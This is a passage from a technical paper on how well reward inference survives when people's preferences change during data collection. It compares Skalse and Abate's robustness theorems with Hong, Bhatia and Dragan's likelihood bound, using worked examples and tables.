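Skalse and Abate prove by counting that the same ambiguity arises in every environment larger than the two-option example. If the person chooses among the best actions with equal probability, there are only finitely many optimal policies, one for each way of marking some actions in each state as best, but there are infinitely many rankings. At least two reward functions with different rankings must therefore share an optimal policy, and the distance between them is some positive number E. For any ε below E, the optimality model breaks the second condition of the definition, which requires the estimate to be within ε of the truth when the model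 is correct. That condition does not involve g, so no kind of misspecification can satisfy the definition. For the three-dish menu, the geometry rules out every ε below 0.87.

The model therefore fails for small ε even before preferences change. In the worst case, the estimate was never close enough for the definition to apply, so the failure does not mean that a small change in preferences must lead to a large loss.

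Requiring only that the estimate have the right optimal policies doesn't make the model robust either. The model meets that standard when it is correct, but Skalse and Abate show that it still isn't robust to any misspecification. This holds for preference change because a change that leaves the optimal policies the same also leaves old data looking just like new data, so nothing is misspecified. Any other change gives the estimate the wrong optimal policies.

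### A bound in units of reward

There is a more elementary guarantee, which follows from the definition of J and does not come from Skalse and Abate. Suppose that no entry of the reward function changes by more than ρ:

|R_new(s, a, s') − R_old(s, a, s')| ≤ ρ for every transition.

The value of any policy then changes by at most ρ + γρ + γ²ρ + …, which is ρ/(1 − γ). Let π_old be an optimal policy for the old reward and π_new one for the new reward. In the worst case, the change in preferences raises the value of π_new by ρ/(1 − γ) and lowers the value of π_old by the same amount. Since π_old was at least as good as π_new to begin with,

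J_new(π_new) − J_new(π_old) ≤ 2ρ/(1 − γ).

With ρ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the person loses at most 0.2 by following the old optimal policy. The argument requires only that π_old did at least as well as π_new under the old reward, so the bound also holds for any other change of policy that does at least as well under that reward.

Whether 0.2 is large depends on what else is at stake. The table compares three changes in a diner's rewards for meat, fish and vegetables, with γ = 0.9 throughout. The loss is the reward she gives up over all future meals if a machine always orders her old favourite.

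| Old rewards | New rewards | ρ | Value bound | Actual loss | Loss as a share of what is at stake | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.99, 0) | (0.99, 1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1% | 0.009 |
| (0.01, 0.005, 0) | (0, 0.005, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 100% | 1 |
| (1, 0.99, 0) | (2, 1.98, 0) | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

In the first row, both approaches give 2 per cent, one by dividing the value bound of 0.2 by the 10 units at stake and the other by multiplying the STARC distance by 2.31.

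The second row describes someone who barely cares what she eats and whose preferences have reversed. The value bound is still 0.2, which is reassuring if small losses of reward don't matter. The estimate is as wrong as possible by the STARC distance, and she does get her least favourite dish every time. Both results are correct, but only the value bound counts a person with weak preferences as having less to lose.

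In the third row, the diner's preferences have only doubled in strength, and the value bound is 20 even though there is no loss. Potential shaping can inflate the bound in the same way. The earlier example of shaping changed one entry by 9 and another by 10, which gives a bound of 200 even though no ranking changes. We can avoid this by first shaping and redistributing R_new to bring it as close as possible to R_old, because neither operation affects regret. We cannot correct for scaling in a similar way. The value bound, like the averaged reward, needs a common unit for preferences at different times, but the STARC distance does not.

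Under the optimality model, however, the value bound does limit the loss. If the person acted optimally during data collection and chose among the best actions with equal probability, the inferred reward has exactly the same optimal policies as R_old, even if it ranks other policies wrongly. A machine that fully optimises the inferred reward therefore follows a policy that was optimal for the old reward, and loses at most 2ρ/(1 − γ) under the new one.

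## Change during data collection as a bounded perturbation of behaviour

When preferences change during data collection, the algorithm fits one reward function to behaviour that several produced. If the change is small, the person's average policy over that period should be close to the one they would have followed with their current preferences throughout. Skalse and Abate analyse errors of this kind, though they do not consider this cause. They define g as a δ-perturbation of f if g differs from f and, for every reward function R under consideration, the policies f(R) and g(R) are at most δ apart.

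Their definition works with any distance between policies. We use the largest difference in the probability of any action in any state, so δ = 0.05 means no action's probability differs by more than five percentage points. The target is again the current reward.

### From a change in reward to a change in behaviour

Suppose that no entry of the reward function changes by more than ρ, and let D be the largest resulting change in Q\*. The value Q\*(s, a) is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the best action in the next state. The first part changes by at most ρ. The second changes by at most γD, because the maximum of several numbers cannot change by more than the number that changes most. So D ≤ ρ + γD, which gives

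D ≤ ρ/(1 − γ).

*Tracking Drift* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proves the same inequality for the soft Q-function, so it also holds for the maximal-causal-entropy model. The paper examines how randomly a learning agent should act while its environment changes, and uses the inequality to bound how fast the best policy can change.

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that if no action value changes by more than D, no Boltzmann probability changes by more than βD/2. Many earlier papers had assumed a constant twice as large. The half comes from the worst case, in which one action's value rises by a small amount h and all the others fall by h. If that action has probability p, its probability rises by about 2βp(1 − p)h, which is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals βh/2.

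Together, the two steps show that a reward change of at most ρ moves every choice probability by at most

βρ / (2(1 − γ)).

For the maximal-causal-entropy model, 1/α replaces β.

With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.01, the bound is 0.05. Some decisions nearly reach it. Suppose someone must move permanently to one of two cities and finds them equally attractive. If every reward in the first city then rises by 0.01 and every reward in the second falls by 0.01, the values of the two moves differ by 0.2, and the probability of choosing the first city rises from 0.50 to 0.55. For everyday choices the bound is usually too loose. In the example with one state and two options, the future is the same whichever option the person takes, so it cancels out and the probability changes by at most 0.005. At γ = 0.99 the general bound is 0.5, which barely constrains the probability.

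### Pooling small changes

The averaged policy is a weighted average of the policies from each period, so it can't be further from the current policy than the most distant of them. More precisely, let ρ_k be the largest difference between any entry of R_k and the same entry of the current reward. In state s, the averaged policy is then within

Σ_k w_k(s) · βρ_k / (2(1 − γ))

of the current policy, where w_k(s) is again the share of visits to s that fall in period k. Since no probability can change by more than 1, a period never contributes more than its share of visits. A brief enthusiasm therefore has little effect on the average, however intense it was.

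A limit on the total change in preferences also bounds the perturbation of behaviour. The Boltzmann-rational policy depends only on the canonical form of the reward, so we can apply this limit to canonical forms and ignore shaping and redistribution. Under a variation budget B, no past canonical form differs from the current one by more than B in any entry. Every behavioural model that such drift can produce, other than f itself, is therefore a δ-perturbation of f with δ = βB/(2(1 − γ)). The inequalities for a single change are published, but their application to pooled data is a new derivation.

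For example, suppose the diner's rewards for meat, fish and vegetables change from (2, 1.8, 0) to (1.8, 2, 0) halfway through data collection rather than after it. She orders meat at 51 per cent of meals and fish at 42 per cent before the change, and the reverse after it. The pooled data show 46.5 per cent for each, which is 4.6 percentage points from her current behaviour. The bound for a single state is 5 points. The algorithm infers (1.9, 1.9, 0), at a STARC distance of only 0.045 from her current reward.

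Small drift is therefore easy to recognise as a δ-perturbation, and in this case the estimate is good. The theorems concern whether the estimate is good in general.

### When similar behaviour implies similar preferences

Skalse and Abate say that f is ε-robust to δ-perturbation if it is ε-robust to misspecification with every δ-perturbation g that satisfies Im(g) ⊆ Im(f). That appears to require checking an enormous number of models, but their second theorem reduces it to a property of f alone. They call f ε/δ-separating if, for all reward functions R_1 and R_2 under consideration,

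d(R_1, R_2) > ε implies that f(R_1) and f(R_2) are more than δ apart.

The theorem states that f is ε-robust to δ-perturbation if and only if it is ε/δ-separating, meaning that very different preferences must produce noticeably different behaviour.

One direction has a short proof. Let R\* be the true reward and R_h the inferred one, so that f(R_h) = g(R\*). Because g is a δ-perturbation of f, g(R\*) is within δ of f(R\*), and so is f(R_h). If f is separating, two reward functions whose policies are within δ of each other are at most ε apart, so R_h is within ε of R\*.

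For the other direction, suppose that f is not separating. Then there are two reward functions, R_1 and R_2, that are more than ε apart but whose policies are within δ of each other. Let g swap the two policies, so that people with R_1 behave as f predicts for R_2 and vice versa, while everyone else behaves as f predicts. This g is a δ-perturbation, and the algorithm mistakes each group for the other. If the two policies are identical, the swap changes nothing, but then f already fails the second condition of robustness, which requires a good estimate when the model is correct.

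The theorem applies to all perturbations, and drift produces only some of them. Changing tastes would not, for example, make two groups of people exchange their behaviour. A positive result for all perturbations would therefore cover drift, but a negative result leaves open whether drift is harmless.

### Why the usual models fail

The third theorem states that no continuous behavioural model is ε/δ-separating under the STARC distance, for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. A model is continuous if small enough changes in the reward function produce arbitrarily small changes in the policy. The Boltzmann-rational and maximal-causal-entropy models are continuous. The optimality model is not, but it fails for small ε anyway, as we have seen.

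The theorem holds because a reward function near zero and its negative are close in Euclidean distance but have a STARC distance of 1. A continuous model therefore gives them almost the same policy, as with θ = 0.02 and θ = −0.02 in the two-option example. For a smaller δ, we can take θ closer to zero.

Changing the distance measure does not solve the problem. The theorem covers every distance between policies that is small whenever Euclidean distance is small, which includes every norm. In the longer paper, Skalse and Abate add that a similar result holds for any distance between rewards that bounds regret from above and below, as STARC does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give a likelihood-based bound that measures the error in Euclidean distance, which avoids the mismatch but loses the link to regret.

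Drift alone can cause this failure. Suppose a person has θ = 0.03 for the first half of the data and θ = −0.01 for the second, while everyone else's preferences stay fixed. The pooled probability of choosing A is 0.5025, so the algorithm infers θ = 0.01 and concludes that the person prefers A. They now prefer B, so the estimate is at the maximum distance of 1, even though the pooled probability is only half a percentage point from their current probability of choosing A. Making both values of θ a hundred times smaller makes the perturbation about a hundred times smaller, but the estimate is still at distance 1. A bound of δ on the perturbation therefore guarantees nothing by itself about the estimate, however small δ is. Skalse and Abate prove the theorem for perturbations in general, and this application to drift is an extension.

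The example matters even though the person loses just 0.01 each time a machine picks A for them, because the inferred preference can be weak when the person never had a weak preference.

### A switch on day 51 or day 49

Suppose a person makes one choice a day for 100 days. They prefer A at first (θ = 1) and B later (θ = −1). Each day, they have a 73 per cent chance of choosing the option they currently prefer. The table compares a person who changes their mind after day 51 with one who changes after day 49.

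| Days preferring A | Days preferring B | Pooled probability of A | Inferred θ | STARC distance from current reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | 0.5046 | 0.018 | 1 |
| 49 | 51 | 0.4954 | −0.018 | 0 |

The two people have the same current preference, and their pooled behaviour differs by 0.009. One estimate ranks policies perfectly, and the other ranks them in reverse order. This time the mistake reduces the person's reward by a full unit per choice.

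If the target were the averaged reward, both estimates would be correct, because the mean of θ is 0.02 in one case and −0.02 in the other. But the correct answers would be a distance of 1 apart, and an error of half a percentage point in the observed frequency would be enough to mistake one for the other. An analyst who treated the choices as independent would need about 47,000 of them to put a frequency of 0.5046 two standard errors from one half. Skalse and Abate point out that estimating a policy from a finite sample is also a perturbation, so the same theorem covers this error.

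This reversal is a large perturbation relative to the current reward, whereas the change from 0.03 to −0.01 was small. The person who switches on day 51 now chooses A 27 per cent of the time, 24 percentage points less than the pooled data suggest. A limit on δ would exclude this person, but a requirement that people have reasonably strong preferences would not, because their preferences were strong every day.

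### Ruling out weak preferences

The negative theorem depends on reward functions close to zero, but the simplest way to exclude them, a minimum Euclidean norm, doesn't avoid the result. The theorem still holds on any set that contains every reward function of some fixed norm c, whatever the value of c.

This is because potential shaping can give a tiny reward function and its negative any larger norm without changing how either one ranks policies. In the two-option example, adding 1 to both entries of (0.005, −0.005) and of its negative gives (1.005, 0.995) and (0.995, 1.005). Both have a norm of about 1.41, but the difference between A and B is still 0.01. Each describes someone who likes both options very much and only slightly prefers one to the other.

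In the longer paper, Skalse and Abate note that assumptions about the true reward could still rule out their counterexample. By contrast, their results on wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics hold even under such assumptions.

Canonical size, which does not change under shaping or redistribution, is the right quantity to restrict. Suppose every permitted reward function has canonical size at least m and at most M, where m is positive. Then for every positive ε there is a positive δ for which the Boltzmann-rational model is ε/δ-separating. This result is not Skalse and Abate's, but it follows from facts they establish.

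The proof considers all pairs of permitted canonical forms that are at a STARC distance of at least ε. Three observations are enough:

1. This set of pairs is closed and bounded, which makes it compact. The upper limit M keeps it bounded. The lower limit m keeps the STARC distance continuous, since that distance jumps only at zero.
2. The distance between the two Boltzmann-rational policies varies continuously over the set and is never zero. Two reward functions with the same policy differ only by shaping and redistribution, so they have the same canonical form and cannot be ε apart.
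3. A continuous function on a compact set attains its minimum. The policies in these pairs are therefore always at least some positive distance δ_0 apart, and any δ below δ_0 will do.

If no pair is that far apart, there is nothing to prove. The argument works equally well for the maximal-causal-entropy model.

The upper limit matters because people with very strong preferences nearly always choose their favourite, so their behaviour reveals little about the rest of their ranking. If one diner's rewards for three dishes are (20, 10, 0) and another's are (20, 0, 10), both order the first dish more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Their policies differ by less than 0.0001, but the STARC distance between their rewards is 0.5.

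Compactness shows that a suitable δ exists but not how large it is. For a single menu of n dishes with β = 1 and ε up to 0.7, any δ below

m · sin(2 arcsin(ε)) · exp(−√2 M) / n^1.5

works. The formula comes from inferring rewards from the logarithms of the choice probabilities, which are most sensitive for dishes the person rarely orders. With three dishes, sizes between 1 and 2, and ε = 0.1, it gives 0.0023, or about a quarter of a percentage point. Raising the upper limit from 2 to 4 reduces it to 0.00013.

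These values are conservative. The diner whose favourite changed from meat to fish had a perturbation twenty times larger than 0.0023, and her estimate was still within 0.1. The margin is wide because the formula covers every possible perturbation, including one that affects only the dish she hardly ever orders.

### The behaviour that the restriction excludes

With only two options, we can calculate the tolerance exactly. If everyone's preference is at least as strong as some minimum |θ|, the model is separating for every δ smaller than the gap between the weakest permitted preferences for A and for B.

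| Minimum \|θ\| | Minimum canonical size | Probabilities of A that no permitted reward produces | δ must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.495 to 0.505 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.141 | 0.450 to 0.550 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.269 to 0.731 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 1.414 | 0.119 to 0.881 | 0.762 |

The tolerance equals the width of the excluded range. A stricter minimum buys more robustness only by declaring more kinds of behaviour impossible.

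This creates a problem with the condition Im(g) ⊆ Im(f), which requires every policy that people actually produce to have a permitted reward that explains it. Someone with |θ| of at least 1 never chooses A half the time if their preferences are fixed and the model is right, but they can if their preferences reverse. Both values of θ in the 100-day example meet the minimum, but the pooled probability of 0.5046 lies in the middle of the excluded range. The only value of θ that explains it is 0.018, which the restriction forbids, so the theorem does not cover this person's history.

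The result depends on the algorithm. A maximum-likelihood fit restricted to |θ| ≥ 1 would choose θ = 1 for the person who switched on day 51 and θ = −1 for the one who switched on day 49. The first estimate would be just as wrong as the unrestricted one, but it would indicate a strong preference instead of a weak one. An analyst who checked the fit would do better, because a frequency near one half is evidence that either the restriction or the assumption of fixed preferences is false.

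Some reversals leave no such evidence. Suppose the person has θ = 4 for 90 per cent of the data, then θ = −1 for the rest. The pooled probability of A is 0.91, which θ = 2.3 fits well. This estimate is a permitted value, but it favours A, which the person no longer prefers. The theorem does not cover this person either, because the pooled behaviour differs from their current behaviour by 64 percentage points and the tolerance is 46.

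With more than two options, even mild drift can put the inferred reward just outside the permitted set. The diner's reward had a canonical size of 1.558 both before and after fish overtook meat. The reward inferred from her pooled behaviour has a canonical size of 1.555, because the two preferences partly cancel. If the minimum were 1.557, no permitted reward would explain her data, even though the estimate is good.

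We can solve this by allowing the inferred reward a wider range than the true one, since the proof that separating models are robust only requires both to lie in a set on which f is separating. We could assume that true rewards have canonical sizes between m and M and let the algorithm return any reward with a canonical size between m/2 and 2M. If a policy gives every action some chance, a small change to the policy causes only a small change in the canonical form that explains it. For small enough drift, the inferred reward therefore always falls within the wider range, and the guarantee holds.

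The margin does not help with reversals. In the two-option example, suppose true preferences have |θ| of at least 1 but the algorithm may return any θ. Someone who now has θ = −1 chooses A with probability 0.269, so the estimate has the right sign as long as pooling raises that probability by less than 0.231. The increase is 0.226 for the person who switched on day 49, just within this limit, and 0.236 for the person who switched on day 51, just over it.

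### Is the restriction realistic?

The lower limit on canonical size is easier to accept in a large environment than in a small one. Canonical size combines preferences over everything the person could do, so someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee may still have a large canonical size because they care about their health or their job. Only a person who hardly cares about anything in the environment falls below the limit. That would be unusual if the algorithm observes someone's whole working day, but if it observes only whether they take tea or coffee, many people would fall below any useful limit.

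The upper limit is harder to defend. A lifelong vegetarian may never order meat, but no finite reward difference makes the Boltzmann-rational probability of meat zero. If an analyst raises M to include people with nearly absolute preferences, the bound from the menu formula worsens exponentially. Behaviour depends on β times the canonical size, so the analyst also needs a range for β to turn limits on reward into limits on behaviour, even though a wrong β does not affect the ranking of policies when the data are clean.

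The pooled data alone cannot determine either limit or the variation budget. For example, a person who chose A half the time may have been indifferent throughout or may have changed their mind halfway.

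## A bound that grows with the amount of change

By the STARC distance, a tiny change in preferences can leave an inferred reward as wrong as possible, because when someone is nearly indifferent between policies, a small change in reward values can reverse their ranking. If we instead measure the error in the reward values themselves, a small change in preferences causes only a limited error. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove a bound of this kind for wrong models of human behaviour. They do not apply it to preferences that change during data collection, but the extension is short.

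### Maximum likelihood

Hong and colleagues describe a reward function by a list of numbers, θ. In the two-option example the list has a single entry, the difference in reward between A and B. Write f_θ for the policy that the assumed model predicts for a person with parameter θ. A maximum-likelihood algorithm chooses the estimate θ̂ that maximises

L(θ) = E[ log f_θ(a | s) ],

where the average runs over the states and actions in the data. With unlimited data this always picks the best available fit, even if no θ reproduces the behaviour exactly. The definition of ε-robustness, by contrast, requires an exact fit.

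The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap between the actual and the predicted behaviour. For two policies p and q in a given state it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) ).

The KL divergence between the policies is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise (Gibbs' inequality). Over several states, we average it, weighting each state by how often the person visits it.

Theorem 2 of the paper shows that small adversarial biases in behaviour can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues illustrate it with a bandit, a problem with a single state. The two-option example has the same weakness. Someone with θ = 10 should choose B about once in 22,000 times. If a slight bias reduces this to once in 485 million, the algorithm infers θ = 20. The divergence between the actual and the predicted behaviour is below 0.00005, but the squared error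 in θ is 100.

Theorem 3 is the positive result. Under two assumptions, the expected squared error satisfies

E‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · KL(actual policy ‖ assumed policy),

where θ\* is the true parameter and c is a positive constant that depends on the model. A better behavioural model then guarantees a better bound on the error.

### The two assumptions

The first assumption is that a single parameter fits the data best. It fails if θ lists the rewards of A and B separately, because adding 1 to both doesn't change how the person behaves. Using only the difference between the two rewards fixes this. In larger environments, potential shaping and S'-redistribution create the same ambiguity, which we can remove by letting θ describe only canonical forms.

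The second assumption, strong log-concavity, is that the logarithm of the predicted choice probabilities, as a function of θ, bends downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some positive constant c. Without this assumption, L might have a long, nearly flat top, so a tiny change in the data could move its maximum a long way.

In the two-option example, the logarithm of either probability bends downwards at a rate of P(A) · P(B), which is 0.25 at indifference and falls towards zero as preferences become stronger. No positive c works for every θ, so the bound needs an upper limit on the strength of preferences.

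| Largest permitted \|θ\| | c | 2/c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 19.0 |
| 4 | 0.0177 | 113 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 811 |

The positive result for perturbations needed an upper limit too, because people with very strong preferences so rarely choose anything but their favourite.

An upper limit is not always enough, because log-concavity can fail. Hong and colleagues give their own counterexample in a three-by-three gridworld, and a diner's choice gives another. She can stay at home, which is worth 0, or go to a restaurant where meat is worth θ/2 and vegetables −θ/2. In the Boltzmann-rational model, she will order whichever she prefers, so with γ = 0.9 going out is worth 0.45|θ|. She goes out 86 per cent of the time if θ is 4 or −4, but only half the time if θ is 0. The log-probability of going out is therefore lower at 0 than at either 4 or −4, so it is not concave in θ. Someone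 who sees only that she often goes out can tell that she cares about the menu, but not whether she will order meat or vegetables.

Seeing her order would settle which dish she likes. But L still has an upward kink at θ = 0 whenever she goes out more than half the time, so L isn't concave.

The maximal-causal-entropy model avoids this problem if the data record every choice and the algorithm weights a choice t steps into an episode by γ^t. Under this model, the log-probability of an action is (Q_soft − V_soft)/α, where V_soft(s) = α log Σ exp(Q_soft(s, a)/α). Summed over an episode, the values of all later states cancel, and what remains is

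α L(θ) = expected discounted reward of the observed behaviour − expected V_soft at the start.

The first term is linear in θ if the reward is. The second term is the most a person could achieve, counting the entropy bonus. It is convex because it is the maximum of a family of linear functions, so subtracting it makes L concave. Once we restrict θ to canonical forms, L bends downwards in every direction, so some positive c exists for any upper limit on canonical size. The cancellation requires the algorithm to assume the right discount factor and dynamics. This derivation adds to Hong and colleagues' analysis and replaces an assumption about individual choices with one about the average, which is all the bound below needs.

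### Extending the bound to drift

When preferences change during data collection, the data follow the averaged policy π̄. Let θ_T be the parameter of the target reward, which may be the current reward or any other permitted one. The following derivation is new and does not come from the paper.

Suppose L is strongly concave with constant c on a convex set of permitted parameters, such as an interval. Since θ̂ maximises L on that set,

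(c/2) · ‖θ̂ − θ_T‖² ≤ L(θ̂) − L(θ_T).

Adding and subtracting the average of log π̄(a | s) turns the right-hand side into a difference of two divergences:

KL(π̄ ‖ f at θ_T) − KL(π̄ ‖ f at θ̂).

By Gibbs' inequality, the second divergence cannot be negative, so dropping it can only increase the total. Therefore

‖θ̂ − θ_T‖² ≤ (2/c) · KL(π̄ ‖ f at θ_T).

The only condition on π̄ is that the divergence be finite, so we need not assume that the person's actual behaviour is log-concave in the reward. This matters for drift because an averaged policy comes from a whole history of rewards and is not a function of any single one.

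KL divergence is convex in its first argument, which means that the divergence of an average is at most the average of the divergences. If w_k is the share of the data from period k, this gives

KL(π̄ ‖ f at θ_T) ≤ Σ_k w_k · KL(π_k ‖ f at θ_T).

When behaviour varies by state, we take each period's divergence over the states the person visited in that period. A short period therefore adds little unless behaviour during it was very different.

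We can also express the bound in terms of the change in reward. Suppose that in period k no entry of the reward function differed from the target by more than ρ_k. No action value then differs by more than ρ_k/(1 − γ), as shown earlier. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, limits the divergence between the two Boltzmann policies to half the square of β times that amount. The result is

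‖θ̂ − θ_T‖² ≤ β² / (c(1 − γ)²) · Σ_k w_k ρ_k².

Halving every change in preferences halves the bound on the error. No such bound is possible for the STARC distance without further restrictions.

### A slip in the printed proof

The printed proof of Theorem 3 uses a different argument, and its last step appears to be wrong. That step takes the difference between the logarithms of the actual and assumed policies at the learned parameter θ̂, and treats its expected value as a KL divergence. This would be correct if the actions came from a person whose true parameter was θ̂, but they come from a person with parameter θ\*, and Gibbs' inequality doesn't apply to the expected difference under that distribution.

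The sign can be wrong. Suppose a person has θ\* = 1 and chooses with β = 2, while the algorithm assumes β = 1 and infers θ̂ = 2. The term is then −0.13, although a KL divergence is never negative. Whenever the assumed model fits the data perfectly, the term equals the negative of a KL divergence.

The inequality itself still holds for any strongly log-concave assumed model. To prove it, we replace π̄ with the person's actual policy and θ_T with θ\* in the argument above. That argument assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample the inequality can fail, because the estimate has some error even when the model is right and the right-hand side is zero.

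### Small drift and a reversal

The table shows the bound for three changes in the two-option example. Each change happens halfway through the data, and the target is the current reward. The value of 2/c is 10.2 because β is 1 and the permitted θ run from −1 to 1.

| θ before | θ after | Estimate | Squared error | Bound from pooled behaviour | Bound from averaging over periods | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
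| 1 | 0.8 | 0.898 | 0.0096 | 0.0102 | 0.021 | 0 |
| 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.22 | 2.35 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the person chooses A 73 per cent of the time before the change and 69 per cent after it. The pooled frequency of 71 per cent gives an estimate about halfway between the two preferences. The bound is only slightly larger than the actual squared error. Averaging over periods doubles the bound, because the convexity step does not use the fact that the pooled behaviour lies between the two policies.

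The last row shows a complete reversal. The pooled frequency is exactly one half, so the algorithm infers indifference. The bound of 1.22 is still fairly tight, but it does not rule out an estimate of the wrong sign. Moving the change by a day in a 100-day record, as in the earlier example, changes the STARC distance to 0 or 1 but barely affects the squared error.

The second row, which repeats the earlier example of weak preferences, has the smallest error in the table and the worst possible ranking.

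### When a small error preserves the ranking

We can turn the bound into a guarantee about ranking if the target preference is strong enough. Let e be the Euclidean distance between the canonical forms of the estimate and the target, and let m be the canonical size of the target. If e is less than m, the ball-and-cone geometry from earlier shows that the STARC distance between the two is at most

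sin( ½ arcsin(e/m) ).

In the two-option example, the estimate has the right sign if its error is smaller than |θ_T|. For the change from 1 to 0.8, the bound limits the error to √0.0102, or about 0.10, which is well below 0.8, so the ranking is guaranteed to be right. The bound gives no such guarantee for the other two changes, because its limit is larger than |θ_T| in both. The limit is 1.10 for the reversal, where |θ_T| is 1, and 0.023 for the change from 0.03 to −0.01, where |θ_T| is 0.01.

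This bound requires a minimum strength only for the target. The estimate can be as weak as the pooled data make it, which avoids the problem that a minimum caused for the perturbation results.

If each entry of the inferred reward is within ρ of the target reward, the person loses at most 2ρ/(1 − γ) when a machine optimises the inferred reward, by the value bound from the earlier section.

### People who are still learning

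Hong and colleagues tested their theory on discrete and continuous control tasks. In one test, the simulated demonstrators were still learning the task. In another, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft safely. The results supported the theory, as the inferred reward was more accurate when the assumed model of behaviour was closer to how the demonstrators acted.

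*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains why such tests are difficult with real people. An experimenter cannot observe a person's true reward function, and asking people to report it introduces other biases. A game with a known objective avoids much of this problem by fixing the goal. The simulated learners also had a fixed goal, and their behaviour changed because their skill did, so neither experiment tested what happens when preferences change.

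Even when a person's goal is fixed, a poor model of how they learn can make it much harder to infer their reward function. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* simulated learners in a five-by-five gridworld with 25 possible reward functions. After 181 attempts at the task, an algorithm that treated the learner as an experienced demonstrator gave the true reward a probability barely above its initial 4 per cent. Inference was worst for the earliest attempts and improved as the learner's behaviour stabilised. An algorithm that modelled the person as learning did much better, even with one parameter of the learning process wrong. For one type of learner, it gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 per cent across most of that parameter's range.

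The theorem guarantees a small error only if the assumed model is close to the actual behaviour. A beginner's behaviour can be far from the expert behaviour that the algorithm assumes, so this contradicts the theorem less than it seems to. Chan and colleagues found something similar in simulations of other departures from rationality. Treating a systematically irrational person as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial beliefs. A model with the right kind of irrationality, even without its exact degree, did better than the noisily rational model.

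Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove a guarantee that shows what makes learners different. Their learner has one true reward function R\* but acts at time t on an estimate of it, R̂_t, choosing according to the Boltzmann formula. The estimates improve, in the sense that

Σ ‖R̂_t − R\*‖_∞ ≤ F(T),

where the sum runs over the first T choices, the norm is the largest error in any entry, and F(T) grows more slowly than T. The observer fits one reward function to the pooled frequencies of all choices so far. After n choices, the average policy is within βF(n)/(2n) of the policy for R\*, so the effect of the learner's early mistakes fades. If F(n) is √n, for example, the average mistake is at most 0.1 after 100 choices and 0.01 after 10,000.

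Converting frequencies back into rewards then multiplies the error by 1/κ, where κ is the smallest choice probability. Rare choices make this factor large, just as they make 2/c large. Finite data add a sampling error, which also shrinks over time.

The averaging step does not depend on why the early choices were different. If we replace R\* with the current reward and R̂_t with the person's reward at time t, the same inequality holds for drift, though this is an extension of the published result. If a preference changes once and then stays fixed, the old data become a shrinking share of the record as it grows, and the pooled estimate converges on the current reward. But if the reversal always falls halfway through the record, F(T) grows in proportion to T, and collecting more data does not help because half of the data are always out of date.

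Learning also tends to distort the pooled data less harmfully than a change in preferences does, because inexperience usually adds noise to evidence about the same reward, while choices made under old preferences are good evidence about a different one. Suppose a person prefers A with θ = 1 but chooses at random until they learn this halfway through the data. The pooled frequency of A is 62 per cent, and the algorithm infers θ = 0.47, which understates the preference but has the right sign. If the person had instead preferred B with θ = −1 during the first half, the estimate would have been 0.

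A person's behaviour can change because their goals or preferences change, or because their understanding does. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) models changes in preferences, goals and understanding of physics, because robotics research had often treated these as static. Good results for people whose understanding improves are no evidence that an algorithm can handle a change in goals.

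### Why the two papers disagree

Hong and colleagues conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, better models of behaviour improve the inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. Both papers prove negative theorems, but they use different kinds of people as examples. In the example with θ = 10, the inferred number is far too large but the ranking is correct, so the STARC distance is 0. In Skalse and Abate's examples, the person is nearly indifferent, and the inferred numbers are almost right but the ranking is reversed.

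The choice of distance explains most of this. Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be close in Euclidean distance and still be very dissimilar, as the second row of the table shows. The bound also counts a uniform change in strength as an error, so it penalises a wrong β even when the ranking is unaffected. A defender of the Euclidean approach can answer that a mistake about a weak preference does the person little harm, but this holds only if the reward values mean something beyond the ranking. They do when an analyst knows β and the same scale applies at different times, which is hard to establish for a person whose preferences are changing.

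Skalse and Abate also object that the data rarely single out one reward function. As long as the algorithm has the right discount factor and dynamics, restricting θ to canonical forms answers this objection for the Boltzmann-rational and maximal-causal-entropy models, but not for the optimality model.

Their third complaint is that strong log-concavity is opaque and that Hong and colleagues do not say whether it usually holds. The restaurant example justifies this concern for the Boltzmann-rational model. For the entropy model, the derivation above reduces the condition to an upper limit on the strength of preferences, but it does not give the size of c, which the two-option table suggests may be very small. According to Skalse and Abate, Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and leave them to future work.

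The remaining difference is that Skalse and Abate's guarantee has to hold for all possible people, so a single bad pair of reward functions defeats it. The likelihood bound depends on how far one person's actual behaviour is from what the model predicts for the target, averaged over the states that person visits. This is less strict, but rare situations still matter. If part of θ affects behaviour only in a state that accounts for 1 per cent of the data, L curves only a hundredth as much in that direction, so 2/c is a hundred times larger.

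Skalse and Abate suggest that a restricted set of reward functions, a probabilistic definition or a weaker distance might give more favourable results than their worst-case analysis. The likelihood bound for drift uses two of these changes: it limits the strength of preferences and uses a weaker distance. It also gives the right ranking for someone whose preferences are reasonably strong and have changed only a little. But to apply it, an analyst needs to know how far behaviour has moved from the current policy, and cannot learn this from the pooled data.

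## Anticipated change as a wrong discount factor

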